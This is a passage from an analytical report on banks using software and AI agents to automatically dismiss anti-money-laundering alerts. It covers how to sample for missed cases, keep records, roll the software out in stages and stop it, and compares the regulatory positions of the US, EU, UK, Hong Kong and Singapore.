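A high overall capture rate can hide a very low rate for one type of crime. Suppose that 25 of the example bank's 500 reportable alerts involve false invoices in foreign trade, and the software dismisses 20 of them. Its capture rate for that crime is 20%, while the overall rate is still 94%. A random sample of 300 dismissed alerts would contain, on average, one of the 20.

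In its advice on showing that a model works, the Dutch Banking Association allows for a target such as 95% recall where a bank has enough reliable labels. It also wants banks to check that no single risk makes up too much of what the model misses. Analysts have to sort the missed cases by type of crime themselves, because a dismissed alert's low score doesn't indicate what the model overlooked.

Samples contain too few misses to do this for every risk, so the association suggests three indirect measures. A bank can count the features that relate to each risk, since a model with no features on invoices or trade is unlikely to detect false invoicing. It can also add up, by risk, how much each feature contributed to the scores of the alerts that reached analysts. It can do the same for the alerts that became SARs.

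These measures are good at exposing a gap of that kind, but they are weaker evidence that no such gap exists, because all three describe the model's inputs or what it finds. A model could have ten features on cash deposits, produce hundreds of SARs from them, and still dismiss every case of one new cash scheme. The association says that low counts don't prove poor coverage, because some crimes are rare, and it wants banks to combine the measures with sampling and expert judgement.

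*Models in alert and event generation*, a baseline published by the Dutch banking association NVB, says that banks accept occasional missed cases in line with their appetite for risk. Like the Wolfsberg Group, the NVB rejects the idea that a new system must find every SAR the old one did. In its white paper, it asks instead for a net improvement, such as more SARs in total or fewer misses for the same work. That standard is reasonable for comparing two systems, but a bank can't show that it has stayed within its risk appetite without estimating what it misses, and for dismissed alerts that estimate has to come from a sample.

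### What no affordable sample will find

Suppose only one of the example bank's 72,000 dismissed alerts in a year concerns terrorist financing. If the bank samples 300 alerts a month, it has a one in 20 chance of reviewing that alert. Even with 2,359 reviews a month, it would miss the alert about three times out of five. To have a 95% chance of including it, the bank has to review 95% of the dismissed alerts, as shown in the last row of the cost table. A year of clean samples is therefore almost no evidence about crimes this rare. Planted cases can show whether the software recognises known forms of terrorist financing, though most banks probably have few real examples to plant. If the bank can't accept the software dismissing even one such alert, it has to exclude alerts that might involve terrorism from automatic dismissal.

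Random samples are also bad at detecting a scheme spread over many small alerts. Suppose that 200 of the example bank's dismissed alerts belong to a network like the one in the Block case, which moved only a small sum through each account. A sample of 300 would include about ten of them on average. But those ten would be mixed in with 290 unrelated alerts and probably divided among several reviewers, each of whom would see an unremarkable payment and agree with the dismissal. The bank would then count no misses in the sample and calculate an upper limit on the miss rate that was far too low.

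Reviewing more alerts one at a time wouldn't help much. The bank could instead draw an alert at random, gather every other alert on accounts that share a device, an address or a counterparty with it, and have one investigator examine them together. A network with 200 alerts is 200 times as likely to be drawn as a lone customer with one. This helps the bank find networks, but it has to correct for the difference when estimating the overall rate. Each group counts as only one review in the rule of three and takes much longer than a single alert, so the bank could review far fewer than 300 groups a month.

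## Which wrong dismissals can be undone

If a post-dismissal sample shows that the example bank's software has been wrongly closing alerts, the bank can reopen them, investigate them and file the missing SARs, provided it kept the records, but it can't undo what happened while the alerts were closed.

Banks monitor transactions for money laundering after the payment, as the Dutch Banking Association notes, so the money may be gone before anyone can read the alert. A wrong dismissal mainly puts later payments at risk. If the bank reopens the alert a year later, an account used to pass on stolen money will probably be empty. The suspicious activity report will also be late, as were the 1,528 that US Bank filed on activity it had missed because of its limits on alerts.

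Other wrong dismissals are easier to undo. If software dismisses an alert about a restaurant owner who keeps some takings off the books, he and his bank records will probably still be there next year, and a late SAR may be nearly as useful as a prompt one.

### Why nobody complains

A bank that wrongly freezes an account usually hears about it within days, because the customer complains when they can't pay the rent. Some of the damage may last, but the customer knows what happened and whom to call.

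A customer has no reason to object when the bank wrongly dismisses an alert on their account. The person harmed is usually someone else, such as a pensioner whose stolen savings passed through the account. She may report the theft to her own bank or the police, but she never learns that another bank dismissed an alert on the account.

The Dutch Banking Association lists customer complaints among the outside feedback that can improve a model. *AML/CFT Regtech* (2023), a set of case studies from Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes one bank that tracks customer feedback on its fraud monitoring. Using this feedback is reasonable, but most of it will come from customers the bank has troubled needlessly. A bank that set its cut-off by complaints would therefore dismiss more and more alerts, and it would not learn from complaints that it had gone too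 far.

### How fast the mistakes add up

The number of cases to recover is the number of misses per month times the months until the bank finds the fault. At 30 misses a month, the example bank has 30 cases to recover after one month and 360 after a year.

Finding the wrong dismissals is the larger job. The software dismisses 72,000 alerts a year, and reopening them all would take the analysts eight months if they worked no new alerts. If the software kept running and the analysts used only their spare capacity of 5,000 alerts a month, it would take more than 14 months. They would have no spare capacity if the bank switched the software off.

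The harm can grow faster than the number of cases. Suppose the software misses about 30 customers a month, and each continues the suspicious activity until the bank discovers the mistake. After *t* months, the activity adds up to about 30 × *t*² / 2 customer-months. That is 15 after one month and 2,160 after a year, so a delay 12 times as long allows 144 times as much activity. The real total would be lower, since some customers stop and others trigger new alerts that reach a person.

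Long delays do happen. Finextra's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority fines Fubon Bank HK$4m* reports that the bank's monitoring failings lasted from April 2019 to July 2022 and included not following up a substantial fall in alerts. Banks can easily mistake such a fall for success, especially if they have just bought software to reduce alerts. Over 39 months, the example bank would dismiss 234,000 alerts, about 1,170 of them reportable.

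### What the bank has to keep

Most faults don't require the bank to reopen every dismissed alert. If an agent misread dates on one kind of alert, staff need to reopen only alerts of that kind, provided they can find them. For each dismissal, the bank should record the rule that raised the alert, the score, the cut-off and the version of the model. It should also keep the customer's data as it stood that day, because addresses, jobs and risk ratings change, and a score recalculated from today's file may not match the original.

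A bank needs to keep a longer record for a language-model agent, covering the agent's searches, their results and its answer. Running the agent again can't replace this record, because the agent may answer differently and the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model.

The record should include a reason as well as a score. The Dutch Banking Association gives an example that lists the groups of features behind a score and the percentage each contributed. A Hong Kong bank that HKMA calls Bank B built a tool that shows how risk factors combine in an alert's score. Such explanations help a later investigator see what the model relied on, but they can't show a payment or document the model never received.

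With original records, a bank can also search for signs that nobody knew about when the alert was closed. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) describes a digital bank that stores the photographs customers submit when they open accounts or confirm their identity. After studying one money-mule case, its staff found the same unknown person in the photographs of several fraudulent account holders. In another case, background details that a summary written at account opening would probably have left out, such as similar furniture or a similar moving vehicle, pointed to a syndicate behind more than 200 accounts.

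### Hibernation and expiry dates

Bank B is also a documented example of hibernation. Its model automatically closes 7% of its money-laundering alerts, and each one stays dormant for 90 days. The bank monitors each alert during that time and reopens it for review if preset conditions are met. Staff also check a sample of the closed alerts. At the example bank, 7% would be 700 alerts a month, with about 2,100 dormant at any time.

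Bank B told HKMA that low reopening rates had given it confidence in the model. This is weak evidence, because an alert comes back only if something new happens within 90 days and one of the conditions detects it. Suppose half of the 30 customers whose alerts the example bank wrongly dismisses each month act again in time, and the conditions detect 60% of those. Only nine of the 30 alerts would come back. If the conditions detected nothing, the reopening rate would be zero, and by Bank B's reasoning the model would look even better. A bank would learn more by investigating a random sample of the alerts that are about to leave hibernation without being reopened.

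The conditions should also use information that the model didn't have. If neither the model nor the conditions use data on trade invoices, an alert about a false invoice will stay dormant however many more invoices follow. A police inquiry or a SAR on someone the customer has paid would be a better trigger, as would a warning from another bank. Hong Kong banks have had a platform for exchanging such information since 2023. Even good triggers fail if the customer waits until day 91 or moves to a bank that doesn't share information.

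Hibernation can take far more than 7% of alerts out of the queue. One bank hibernated 15,325 of 46,033 alerts, according to *Large Retail Bank Uses AI to Reduce False Positives by 33%*, a marketing case study from the software vendor NICE Actimize. That figure measures the work saved, not how many of the hibernated alerts were reportable.

Exemptions from monitoring, such as Rabobank's "Verified List", should also expire on a fixed date, even if the customer's pattern hasn't changed. A date alone isn't enough. Under US Bank's 90-day rule, a customer depositing $9,900 a day could have put in $891,000 before the 90 days ended, and a 30-day limit would only have cut that to $297,000. Expiry dates also fail when staff renew exemptions without reviewing them, which is likely if hundreds expire on the same day.

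A bank could also wait, say, 60 days before making any closure final. This adds little if the bank keeps good records, because staff can reopen a closed alert anyway. The delay matters when closing an alert triggers other steps, such as lowering the customer's risk rating, deleting data or adding the alert to the training set as a harmless example. Those steps should wait until people have reviewed that month's sample. Only reasoning like this supports expiry dates and closing delays, whereas hibernation has at least Bank B's thin results.

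### Going back over old dismissals

A bank can rescore its old dismissals whenever the model or the facts change. *Industry Perspectives on Best Practices* (2024), from ACIP, a Singapore partnership of banks and authorities, describes a bank that does something close to this every month for alerts closed by anyone, including analysts.

It rescores each alert closed in the previous month for how likely it is to need a SAR. It then assigns high scores to customers named in SARs, police seizure orders or orders to produce records. It passes part of each customer's score to the people they have paid or are connected with, and a smaller part at each further step. Investigators review the customers with the highest combined scores.

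A model meant to find customers the bank's other controls had missed was tested on one group of business customers. Of those reviewed, 35% went on to a second-level review, and 29% of these second-level reviews led to a SAR, or about one SAR for every ten customers reviewed. Some of these customers may have scored highly because of their connections, without any closed alert, so the test doesn't show how many wrong dismissals the model corrected. HKMA describes a regional bank that runs a similar model as a final layer of control alongside its existing monitoring system.

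The Singapore model learns from past SARs, and ACIP warns that it isn't tuned to pick up new kinds of crime immediately. The model also passes scores along connections. Singapore's state pension fund deals with a great many people, so a police order that happened to mention it could raise scores across the customer base. To prevent this, the bank exempts such bodies and weakens the scores that pass through them.

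Re-scoring dismissed alerts takes little work compared with reopening them all. If the example bank re-scored its 72,000 dismissals and 2% rose above the cut-off, analysts would have 1,440 alerts to read, less than a week's work. The new scores should use everything the bank has learned since each alert, because that information is the reason for looking again. A retrospective test would have to exclude it.

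A later case on the same customer is another chance to find a wrong dismissal. According to HKMA (2024), monitoring systems that use AI usually draw on previous alerts, the results of their reviews and past SARs. But an investigator who sees three earlier alerts marked "closed" may take them as evidence of innocence, even if no person ever read them, so the record should say that software closed them. Three pairs of $9,900 deposits, each dismissed separately, might then look like structuring when someone reads them together.

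Whenever a bank files a new SAR on a customer whose earlier alert was dismissed, it should check whether that dismissal was wrong. This takes almost no extra work and finds some wrong dismissals, but only among customers who come to the bank's attention again.

### Widening the software's work in stages

A bank that doesn't yet know how quickly it will notice a fault should keep the number of monthly misses small. If the example bank began by dismissing 500 alerts a month at the same miss rate, a fault that went unnoticed for a year would leave 30 cases to recover, the same number as in one month at full scale. The bank could start with simple rules that anyone can check, such as closing an exact duplicate of an alert that an analyst already has open. It could then let the model dismiss one type of alert, and add others as the sample results came in.

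Some banks have introduced models in stages like these. One bank in HKMA's 2023 case studies planned to add machine learning to its fraud monitoring product by product, starting with credit cards and running the model alongside the existing process before committing to it. Another trained a model on a year of money-laundering alerts, tested it for six months and used it to rank alerts, leaving automatic closure as a long-term goal. A bank in Singapore replaced its monitoring rules with a model for two customer segments. These examples show that staged release is practical, but not that it prevented any misses.

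The Hong Kong bank chose credit cards partly because it had suitable training data. A bank choosing where to let software dismiss alerts should also consider where mistakes would be easiest to reverse, which may be in a different product. The early stages of a rollout tend to cover the easiest alerts, so good results in them are only weak evidence that the next stage will be safe.

### When to stop, and who takes over

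Bank B's procedure for model drift is to investigate the cause and retrain the model. But if the example bank's software kept running during a two-month investigation, it would dismiss another 12,000 alerts.

The bank therefore also needs to decide in advance when the software will stop dismissing alerts and people will resume. It might stop the software when a monthly sample of 300 contains four or more misses. At the usual 30 misses a month, this rule would cause a needless stop in about 6% of months. If misses rose to 84 a month, it would stop the software in about 61% of months, so the bank would usually catch the change within two months. Some events justify stopping without waiting for a sample, such as a lost data feed, a dismissed planted case or an unexplained fall in alerts like the one at Fubon.

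The Dutch Banking Association says that effective oversight needs controls the system can't override, and people with the authority and training to use them. It also needs enough analysts to do the work. With the software running, only 4,000 alerts a month reach a person, so the example bank may be tempted to cut its staff to match. The table shows what would happen if it then had to stop the software for three months, assuming again that a review costs $50:

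| Alerts analysts can work each month | Backlog after three months | Monthly cost of the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 3,000 | $250,000 |
| 8,000 | 6,000 | $200,000 |
| 6,000 | 12,000 | $100,000 |
| 4,000 | 18,000 | none |

Dismissing 6,000 alerts saves $300,000 a month, so a reserve that can keep the backlog to 6,000 uses up two-thirds of the saving. Without a reserve, managers would have a strong reason to leave faulty software running, much as US Bank based the number of alerts it raised on its staffing. Hiring contractors after stopping the software would risk repeating Coinbase's experience.

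The reserve costs less if its analysts have other useful work that can wait, such as investigating the monthly samples or re-examining old dismissals. The bank also needs fewer reserve analysts if it can stop the software for one type of alert at a time, which is another reason to introduce the software one type at a time.

Analysts also need practice. HSBC used to pass alerts up through several levels of staff. According to Regulation Asia's *Shedding Light on HSBC's Use of Machine Learning for Transaction Monitoring*, the bank now sends them all directly to skilled investigators, who handle each case from start to finish. This keeps expertise in the bank, but if HSBC had to return to rules that produced its old volume of alerts, those investigators would have about two and a half times as many to handle. A bank without first-level reviews may also find it harder to train new investigators.

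At the example bank, analysts would get used to a queue in which almost one alert in eight is reportable. If the software were stopped, that would fall to one in twenty. An inexpensive but untested way to keep analysts ready for this is to switch the software off for one randomly chosen working day each month, which would send them about 300 alerts that it would have dismissed. Alerts from a single day may be too alike to replace the random sample, but the exercise would show whether the bank could take the work back from the software.

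## What the rules allow and require

The main money-laundering laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Singapore require a bank to monitor its customers, report what it suspects and keep adequate controls. They mostly leave the methods to the bank, and they don't require a person to read every alert. It is harder to say what the example bank would have to show a supervisor who asked about the 6,000 alerts its software closes each month.

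### US law in force

The phrase "has reason to suspect" is the most important part of the SAR rule for software dismissal, because a bank's records can contain that reason before any employee has connected the facts. If software closes three alerts in a row on a student's paired $9,900 deposits, the 30-day filing period may never have started. An examiner who reviews the account a year later could still argue that the bank had reason to suspect structuring all along, and a low model score would be a weak defense.

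The law protects a bank from lawsuits over the SARs it files, but offers no comparable protection when the bank fails to file a report it should have filed. Regulators have also been more explicit about automated filing than about automated dismissal. In a 2019 interpretive letter, the OCC accepted one bank's plan to generate SARs automatically for certain structuring cases. The letter is a poor precedent for automatic dismissal, because a wrongly dismissed alert leaves the authorities without a report they should have received, rather than with one they didn't need.

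Banks must also run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. Since 2021, the statute has required that the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme be "performed by" persons in the United States. FinCEN (2026), in its proposal for new programme rules, treats this as a rule about location, though the words could be read as a ban on letting software decide. Under FinCEN's reading, the officer in charge must be in the country and within reach of regulators, but staff abroad may still do some of the work.

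New York has the most specific binding rule on alerts. Part 504 of the state financial regulator's rules covers banks that the state charters or licenses. It requires each bank to have written protocols on how it investigates alerts, how it decides which ones lead to a report, which individuals are responsible for that decision and how it documents the process. The bank must also keep testing whether its thresholds and assumptions still make sense, and its board or a senior officer must certify compliance each year. A bank could probably let software close alerts under such a rule, but it would have to name the people responsible for closing them.

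An early draft of Part 504 would have forbidden banks to treat a lack of staff to review alerts as a reason for changing their monitoring. The final version dropped that ban, but the regulator later penalised NongHyup's New York branch for much the same conduct.

The federal examiners' manual gives similar guidance, advising banks not to tailor the volume of alerts solely to existing staffing levels. That doesn't prevent the example bank from dismissing 6,000 alerts a month, but the bank should be able to show that it would have chosen the same cut-off with twice as many analysts. A cut-off based on the cost of a review and the harm from a miss passes this test, because neither figure depends on the size of the queue. OCBC's cut-off of 0.8 produces about as many cases as its analysts can handle, so a US examiner would probably ask whether the bank chose it for that reason.

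FinCEN's 2025 answers to banks' questions don't require a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR. A bank not covered by New York's rule could therefore use software to close thousands of alerts without recording a reason for any of them, but it would then have trouble showing an examiner that the closures were sound.

### The 2026 guidance on models

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. It is now the main US guidance on testing statistical models, replacing the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. It also replaced a 2021 statement on how the earlier guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems, which no longer have a separate statement.

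The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition treats the different ways of closing an alert quite differently:

| How the bank closes the alert | Position under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule, such as "close exact duplicates" | Not a model |
| A triage model's score | A model |
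| A language-model agent's decision | Outside the guidance |

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", but they still expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls on any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Banks now have more federal advice on testing a boosted-tree model, a method with years of published results, than on testing an agent that writes persuasive reasons for closing an alert. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day as the guidance, announced that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

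The guidance recommends examining a triage model more closely the more the bank relies on it and the more important its purpose is. Both reliance and importance would be high for the example bank's model, which decides what happens to 60% of alerts and helps the bank meet a legal duty. The bank would normally validate the model before first using it. If an urgent need, such as a growing backlog, led the bank to use the model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

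The guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes. A lender learns these easily because borrowers either repay or default. A bank may not learn whether it was right to dismiss an alert unless someone investigates, so for a triage model the recommendation is in effect a case for reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts. The agencies don't mention such samples or suggest a size.

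Software is harder to check when a bank buys it, because the vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still recommend that the bank understand how the product works, have someone validate it and monitor its results. A vendor's case study showing that its customers review a third fewer alerts would do little to meet those recommendations. The bank could at least plant old SAR cases among the alerts and review a sample of the alerts the software dismisses, since neither test requires access to the code.

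The guidance is not enforceable in itself. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for failing to follow it. But they may still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner therefore couldn't fault the example bank merely for skipping the comparison with real outcomes, but could fault it if it failed to file SARs as a result.

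FinCEN, which wasn't a party to the earlier guidance on models, shares some banks' concern that such principles may be too burdensome and "ill-fitted" to illicit finance. The concern has some merit, because methods designed for loan losses assume that the losses eventually show up, while illicit activity missed in dismissed alerts is hard to observe. But that difficulty is a poor reason to check for misses less often, so if the usual test doesn't suit dismissed alerts, the bank needs a different one.

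### What FinCEN has proposed

FinCEN proposed its programme rules ten days before the model guidance was published. The OCC, the FDIC and the credit-union regulator issued a matching proposal at the same time, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described FinCEN's and the Federal Reserve's versions as proposals, so no bank can yet rely on them.

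Under the proposal, a bank would have to "establish" its programme by designing it properly and keeping the design up to date, and "maintain" it by carrying it out in all material respects. If the design was sound, regulators would generally take major action under the programme rule only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out.

The distinction could matter a good deal to a bank that automates dismissals. Suppose the example bank's procedures require staff to check a sample of 300 dismissed alerts a month, and one month they check only 280. That looks like the sort of isolated lapse that would no longer lead to major enforcement action. If the procedures had never required any check of dismissed alerts, an examiner could call that a design fault, and the new limit on enforcement wouldn't apply.

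Missing 30 reportable alerts a month would probably not count as a systemic failure if the misses were scattered across many kinds of alert and came from a cut-off that the bank had chosen carefully and kept testing. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without doing so. Software that dismissed 20 of the 25 cases of false invoicing would be much harder to defend. FinCEN's examples of failure include monitoring systems that don't capture material volumes or types of transactions, and a programme can fail in that way even if it captures 94% of reportable alerts overall.

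FinCEN also expects banks to act on warnings from sources such as independent tests, examiners' comments, staff concerns and management reports, including those that track backlogs. A bank that didn't reasonably address such warnings would risk enforcement. Examiners would also ask whether the bank should have known of shortages of staff or technology that stopped the programme from working. A bank therefore couldn't excuse those shortages by saying it didn't know about them, even if it had received no warnings because it didn't sample its dismissed alerts.

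Under the proposal, using AI could count in a bank's favour. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the bureau's director would consider whether a bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme when deciding whether to act against it. FinCEN adds in the proposal that responsible experiments wouldn't increase a bank's risk of major action solely because the technology was new. But the bank would have to show effectiveness to get this credit. If the example bank reported only that it had cut its analysts' queue from 10,000 alerts to 4,000, it would show that it had reduced their workload. An estimate of its capture rate, or a rise in SARs that investigators found useful, would be better evidence of effectiveness.

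The proposal would also let banks move staff from lower-risk to higher-risk customers without fear that examiners will second-guess every choice. This is the strongest support in any of the US texts for dismissing alerts that are very unlikely to be reportable. FinCEN limits it with an example close to the two $9,900 deposits. It says a bank shouldn't automatically dismiss patterns consistent with structuring as having little value to the police without determining whether they might be connected to something worse, such as drug trafficking. The example concerns how a bank assesses its risks, not how it handles each alert, but a bank that wrote an auto-close rule for small structuring alerts would need to have made that determination first.

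Independent testing would remain compulsory, and a consultant who helped to develop the bank's controls couldn't also test them. FinCEN wants testers to use objective criteria and not to substitute their own judgement for the bank's. But a tester who finds that automated dismissals have a miss rate of 0.5% can't say whether that is too high unless the bank has already set a limit. Without one, the tester must either pass the software or impose a personal opinion.

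The proposed limit on enforcement wouldn't cover other violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, including failures to file SARs, as McDermott points out in *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* (2026). A regulator could accept that the example bank's programme was sound and still pursue the bank for not filing reports on the 30 dismissed cases. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, FinCEN aims to reduce the burden of compliance. McDermott doubts that the drafts would reduce it much, because the standards largely follow what regulators already expect.

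### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation is more explicit. It applies from 10 July 2027, and until then banks follow national laws based on earlier directives. Article 76 allows a bank to make decisions by automated processing, including AI, under three conditions. The system may use only data the bank obtained through customer due diligence. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention". The customer may also ask for an explanation and challenge the outcome, unless the outcome concerns a report of suspicion.

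The rules require a person only for decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, or to increase or decrease the due diligence the bank applies. Closing an alert is not one of these decisions, so on a plain reading, software may do it alone.

The opposite reading has some merit, because the regulation counts transaction monitoring as part of due diligence. One could argue that a bank that closes an alert unread has decreased the due diligence on that customer. This argument seems weak if the bank keeps monitoring the account exactly as before. It is much stronger if the closure has lasting effects, such as lowering the customer's risk rating or exempting the account from further alerts. US Bank's 90-day rule and Rabobank's "Verified List" would both have reduced monitoring in this sense. No court can settle the question before the regulation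 applies, so a cautious bank would separate closing an alert from changing how closely it watches the customer, and have a person approve any such change.

Two other articles may restrict software dismissal more than the human intervention requirement does. Article 69 requires a bank to assess its customers' activity against any relevant fact that it knows or possesses. A triage model that uses only amounts and dates leaves out most of what the bank possesses, such as a file note about a car sale or a past police inquiry. Article 77 requires the bank to keep a record of each assessment for five years, including the information considered and the result, even if it made no report. This is nearly the opposite of FinCEN's position on documenting decisions not to file.

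Article 69 requires a bank to consider everything it knows, but Article 76 allows its automated decisions to use only due-diligence data. A police order or a warning from another bank arguably falls outside that category. If so, a bank in the EU couldn't let a model like OCBC's, which counts the police orders on a customer, close alerts without human review. The bank could instead send every alert on a customer with such a record to a person, and let software decide only when it holds nothing but due-diligence data on the customer.

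The EU's general data-protection law also limits fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects on the person concerned. Wrongly dismissing an alert usually harms someone other than the customer who was flagged, so the law does little to prevent it.

The AI Act is also unlikely to add many requirements. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, but doesn't mention banks' monitoring for money laundering. A triage model is therefore probably not high-risk, so the requirement to help overseers stay aware of automation bias wouldn't apply to it. The same model would probably be high-risk if a bank used it to refuse loans.

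More detail should come from AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. The 2024 regulation gave it until 10 July 2026 to issue guidelines on monitoring customers and their transactions. Such guidelines don't bind banks as the regulation does, but supervisors use them to judge whether a bank's methods are good enough.

### The two bunq cases

A Dutch case shows that a court may protect a bank's choice of method. The Dutch central bank ordered bunq, an app-based bank in Amsterdam, to change how it vetted customers. bunq relied heavily on data analysis where other banks questioned each customer, and it took the central bank to court.

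In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, largely sided with bunq. The law required the bank to understand its customers and the risks they posed, but let it choose how. The supervisor therefore had to show that bunq's approach did not achieve this, and on the main points the supervisor had not done so. The tribunal upheld some of the criticisms, including one about bunq's checks on the wealth of politically exposed customers (people in prominent public positions, and those close to them).

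bunq celebrated the ruling as a victory for AI. It was a narrower one for automatic dismissal, because the main dispute was about how the bank got to know its customers, and not about whether software could close alerts.

In 2025 the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million after finding that it hadn't followed up signs of possible money laundering thoroughly enough in 2021 and early 2022. That period came before the tribunal's ruling, so the fine didn't punish bunq for relying on it. The fine is also consistent with the ruling, because the central bank lost that case for objecting to a method without proving it inadequate, whereas it based the fine on alerts that bunq had handled badly.

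The tribunal's reading of Dutch law would make it hard for a supervisor to ban, on principle, the use of software to dismiss alerts. But the supervisor can reopen a few dozen closed alerts, and if it finds several that any competent investigator would have reported, the sophistication of the model won't help the bank much.

### The United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Singapore

UK law puts part of the duty to report on individuals. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff commit an offence if they fail to report money laundering that they know of, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect from information received through their work. Most meet this duty by telling the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to report to the authorities.

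If software dismisses an alert that no employee ever sees, it is hard to say that the information came to anyone, so the personal duty may not fall on anyone. The bank must still monitor its customers. In practice, responsibility moves from the analyst who would have read the alert to the managers who decided to let software dismiss it unread.

In its 2022 review of financial-crime controls at challenger banks, the newer rivals of the large UK banks, the FCA criticised the inconsistent and inadequate reasons staff gave for discounting alerts, as well as investigation notes that lacked basic information. A bank whose software closed alerts and recorded only a score as the reason would probably face the same criticism.

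Hong Kong's supervisor, the HKMA, encourages banks to use AI in monitoring. In September 2024 it told them to study whether they could use AI to detect suspicious activity, and to draw up plans for doing so. It also published Bank B's automatic closures as an example for other banks. This shows that the HKMA doesn't object to automatic closure in itself, though it doesn't give other banks formal approval. A bank that copied the closures without the hibernation and the sample checks couldn't claim the same support.

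Hong Kong and Singapore both require banks to look into the background and purpose of unusual transactions and to record their findings. Neither set of rules specifies whether a model's score counts as a finding. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover generative AI and agents, which US agencies left out of their own guidance five months later. A bank that operates in both Singapore and the US may therefore end up testing its agents to Singapore's standard because there is no US equivalent.

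### Who answers for a software dismissal

In all five jurisdictions the bank is responsible for a wrong dismissal, whether an analyst, a model or a vendor's agent made it. The EU's 2024 regulation also forbids banks to outsource the approval of the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A vendor may run the model, but the bank must approve those criteria, which presumably include the score below which nobody reviews an alert.

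The compliance officer is the natural person inside the bank to answer for alert closures. FinCEN expects this officer to have real authority over the programme, enough staff and technology, and no other duties that interfere with the role. If responsibility for closures shifts to developers and data scientists, as it did at the bank that Gerlings and Constantiou studied, the officer is answerable for decisions made with a tool that other people understand better.

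Regulators can penalize individuals too, as they did US Bank's former chief operational risk officer. A manager who approves a cut-off without asking what it misses may also risk a penalty, particularly in New York, where a board or senior officer certifies the monitoring every year.

Analysts are more exposed to blame when they approve a software agent's recommendation than when software closes the alert alone, because their names are on the file. But in the Coinbase case, regulators blamed the company for its contractors' hurried reviews, and they would probably have done the same if an agent had drafted the reviews.

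### What the texts agree on and what they leave out

The requirements compare as follows, with proposals left out:

| | May software close an alert that nobody has read? | What the bank should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal rule forbids it | Controls that work and independent tests; in New York, also written protocols and named decision-makers |
| European Union, from July 2027 | Apparently yes, unless it reduces due diligence | An assessment against all known facts, with a record of the result |
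| United Kingdom | No general ban | Adequate monitoring and, from FCA criticism, sound reasons for closures |
| Hong Kong | The supervisor has published an example | Written findings on unusual transactions |
| Singapore | No general ban | Written findings on unusual transactions |

Supervisors in these places broadly agree that a bank should match its effort to its risks, have enough staff and check whether its systems work. They also accept that some crime will get through. They disagree most about records. The EU will require a record of every assessment, while US federal guidance does not require one when a bank decides not to file a suspicious activity report.

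None of the texts sets a tolerable miss rate or a minimum capture rate. They also don't specify how many dismissed alerts a bank should sample, how confident it should be in the result, or how many misses should lead it to stop using the software. The Dutch banks' paper mentions 95% recall as a possible target, but it is a non-binding industry document. Two banks could follow the same rules and have capture rates of 98% and 80%, and neither could tell from the law whether its rate was high enough.

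Regulators have reasons not to set a numerical standard for missed alerts. A bank can lower its miss rate by raising more harmless alerts, and it can raise its measured capture rate by reviewing the sample carelessly. A single figure would also give a missed tax evader the same weight as a missed terrorist financier. A regulator that announced that 5% of reportable alerts could go unread would have to defend that figure after the first serious crime among them.

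Because regulators have not said what miss rate they would accept, a bank that honestly samples its dismissed alerts is at a disadvantage to one that never checks. It will find alerts it should have reported and create a written record of its misses, without knowing whether a regulator will consider the number acceptable. Regulators could reduce this disadvantage without setting a miss rate. They could specify how to draw and review the sample, and promise not to penalise a bank merely for misses found by a properly conducted sample, provided that it files the missing reports and corrects the fault. FinCEN's proposal partly addresses the problem by tolerating isolated failures, but a bank could still be held liable for each SAR it should have filed.
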